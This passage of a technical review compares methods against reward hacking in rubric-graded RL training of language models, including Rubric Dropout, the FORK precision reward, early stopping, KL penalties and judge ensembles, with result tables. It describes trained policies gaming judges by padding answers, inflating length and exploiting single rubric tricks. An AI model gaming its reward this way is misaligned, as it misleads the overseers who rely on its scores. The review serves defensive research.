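where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 if the draft meets it. All drafts for the same prompt face the same selection, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still checks the full rubric in one call, and the change costs nothing extra.

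The idea comes from a standard technique for training neural networks, which switches off random units so that the network can't depend on any one of them. The average effect on a draft's advantage, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is only a change of scale. What changes is how much the advantage varies from one selection to another. If $\delta_k$ is the difference between the draft's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average, and each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the variance is

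$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two drafts are each one point ahead of their group, and half of the criteria drop out. If a single criterion accounts for the whole lead, the variance of the lead is 0.25. If ten criteria contribute 0.1 each, it is 0.025. So the update is less consistent for a draft that relies on one trick than for one that is slightly better in many ways. The paper presents this as an intuition, not an established explanation. An obvious weakness is that a trick that earns points in half of the steps is still reinforced on average.

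The table gives results for models with 8 billion parameters. The scores come from the stronger judge, and the last column gives the share of all criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected.

| Domain and dropout | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 400–600 | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine, 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
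| Medicine, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science, 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| Science, 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Without dropout, the science score fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half of the criteria were dropped. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the drafts also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

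The medical gains may be mostly noise. Nearly every result comes from a single run, but the team ran 50% dropout twice for the 4-billion-parameter medical model. The late average was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The gains of 6 to 7 points in science at the largest model size are harder to explain by chance.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears half of the time. Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. The largest gain, on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, shrinks to less than a point when both runs of each method are included.

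### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Dropout leaves the rubric's omissions as they were, since a random part of an incomplete rubric is also incomplete. *Eat Your Precision* instead adds a measure of everything the answer contains. Its method, called FORK, splits an answer into $n$ units of roughly one sentence each. A sentence counts only if it is both necessary ($N_i = 1$) and factually correct ($C_i = 1$), and precision is the share of sentences that count:

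$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i$$

A judge decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to the rubric's criteria. Each criterion carries one point of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. If an answer repeats the same idea in four sentences, each gets a quarter of the credit. A sentence counts as unnecessary if its total credit falls below a threshold that the judge sets for each answer.

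The reward combines precision with the usual rubric score, here called recall and written $R$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. Suppose 12 of a report's 20 sentences count, and the report meets half of its rubric. Its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.5, so with $\beta = 1$ its reward is about 0.55. Adding 20 sentences, only two of which count, might raise recall to 0.6, but precision would fall to 0.35 and the reward to 0.44. The longer report would have scored higher under the ordinary rubric reward.

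The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and had GPT-5.4 evaluate the results. For the win rate, GPT-5.4 compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's without seeing the rubric.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | — | 2,432 |
| Rubric only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
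| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria rewarded necessary and correct content, which is what precision measures. They hardly helped, most likely because they were only two items in a sum with about 30 others. How precision and recall are combined also matters. A simple average produced a policy with 55.3% precision but only 26.2% recall, because gains in one could make up for losses in the other. With $\beta = 1.25$, precision was 49.0% and recall was 35.8%, the same recall as for the rubric alone.

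A reward based on the judge's overall preference nearly matched FORK's win rate with a much simpler procedure. FORK's clearest advantage over it is better coverage of the rubric. The rubric-only policy's very low win rate may also be partly due to GPT-5.4's instructions, which came from Mahmoud and colleagues and told it to penalise long answers with errors. FORK's win rate rose to 84.8% under different instructions, but the researchers didn't retest the rubric-only policy under them.

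FORK did not make the answers more accurate than the untrained model's. GPT-5.4 rated their factual correctness at 4.81 out of 7, compared with 4.90 before training and 3.77 after training on the rubric alone. The training judge's verdicts on factual correctness correlated at 0.70 with those of three frontier models, so the judge will accept some false sentences.

Which sentences count as necessary also depends on the rubric. If the rubric omits a drug interaction, a sentence warning about that interaction counts as unnecessary, and training discourages it. A policy could also add harmless padding to a useful sentence without penalty, because the method counts sentences, not words. The method suits stories poorly, since few sentences in good fiction exist to meet a stated requirement.

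### Comparison with simpler remedies

Some remedies limit optimisation pressure, some make the proxy harder to satisfy, and others change it during training.

| Remedy | How it acts | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Limits the pressure | Independent scores at regular intervals |
| Stronger KL penalty | Limits the pressure | Running the starting model on every draft; useful changes lost |
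| Several reward models | Makes the proxy harder to satisfy | Training and running every model |
| FORK | Makes the proxy harder to satisfy | Several more judgements per draft |
| Rubric Dropout | Changes the proxy at every step | Almost none |
| Dynalize | Changes the proxy as new flaws appear | A judge for every draft and a large model every few steps |

Stopping training early is a strong alternative to the newer methods. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, keeping the best checkpoint of the ordinary run would have recovered about three quarters of the difference between the two final counselling scores, and nearly as much for stories. In *Rubric Dropout*, the best science checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5%, about ten points higher than the late average with dropout. Dropout mainly helps when training runs too long. Dynalize also raises the best checkpoint's score, from 3.69 to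 3.92 in counselling and from 58.9 to 62.1 in stories.

These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of early stopping, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. A designer should therefore choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure its quality on another. Early stopping also helps only if quality rises at first. In the medical experiments of *Eat Your Precision*, the rubric-only policy's win rate against the untrained model fell throughout training. By that measure, no checkpoint improved on the untrained model, and only a different reward could help.

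A KL penalty needs no independent judge during training, but the designer still needs one to choose the penalty's strength. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like early stopping. It can also block useful changes along with harmful ones. None of the three newer methods has been compared directly with a stronger KL penalty.

Combining several reward models helps when they make different mistakes. If only one of four models favours "quantum entanglement", averaging their scores cuts the phrase's advantage to a quarter. But models trained on similar data tend to share faults. If half of each model's error variance is common to all four, averaging them leaves 62.5% of a single model's error variance and reduces the typical error by only about a fifth. *Rubric Dropout* notes that this approach requires training and running extra models. One paper it cites reports in its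 title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A designer could also combine these methods by rewarding precision, dropping random criteria and stopping training when an independent score peaks, since each addresses a different weakness. Whether the gains would add up is unknown.

### Who measures the improvement?

Language models gave nearly all the quality scores for these newer remedies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger judge for *Rubric Dropout*, although physicians had written the medical criteria it applied. GPT-5.4 evaluated FORK. For Dynalize, a model played both the patient and the judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds that the preferences of such judges don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Agreement among several judges makes it less likely that a score reflects one model's quirks, but the judges may all favor the same kind of text.

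Human readers can't score every draft, but they can compare a few checkpoints. At the price Rajendhran and colleagues paid, a little over $5 per rating, 100 readings each of the best and the final checkpoint would cost about $1,100. The readers would need enough time and the right expertise, since people in a hurry also accept confident errors. The cost is small for a training run that takes days on expensive hardware, and the comparison would show whether readers also prefer the checkpoint the judge scores highest.
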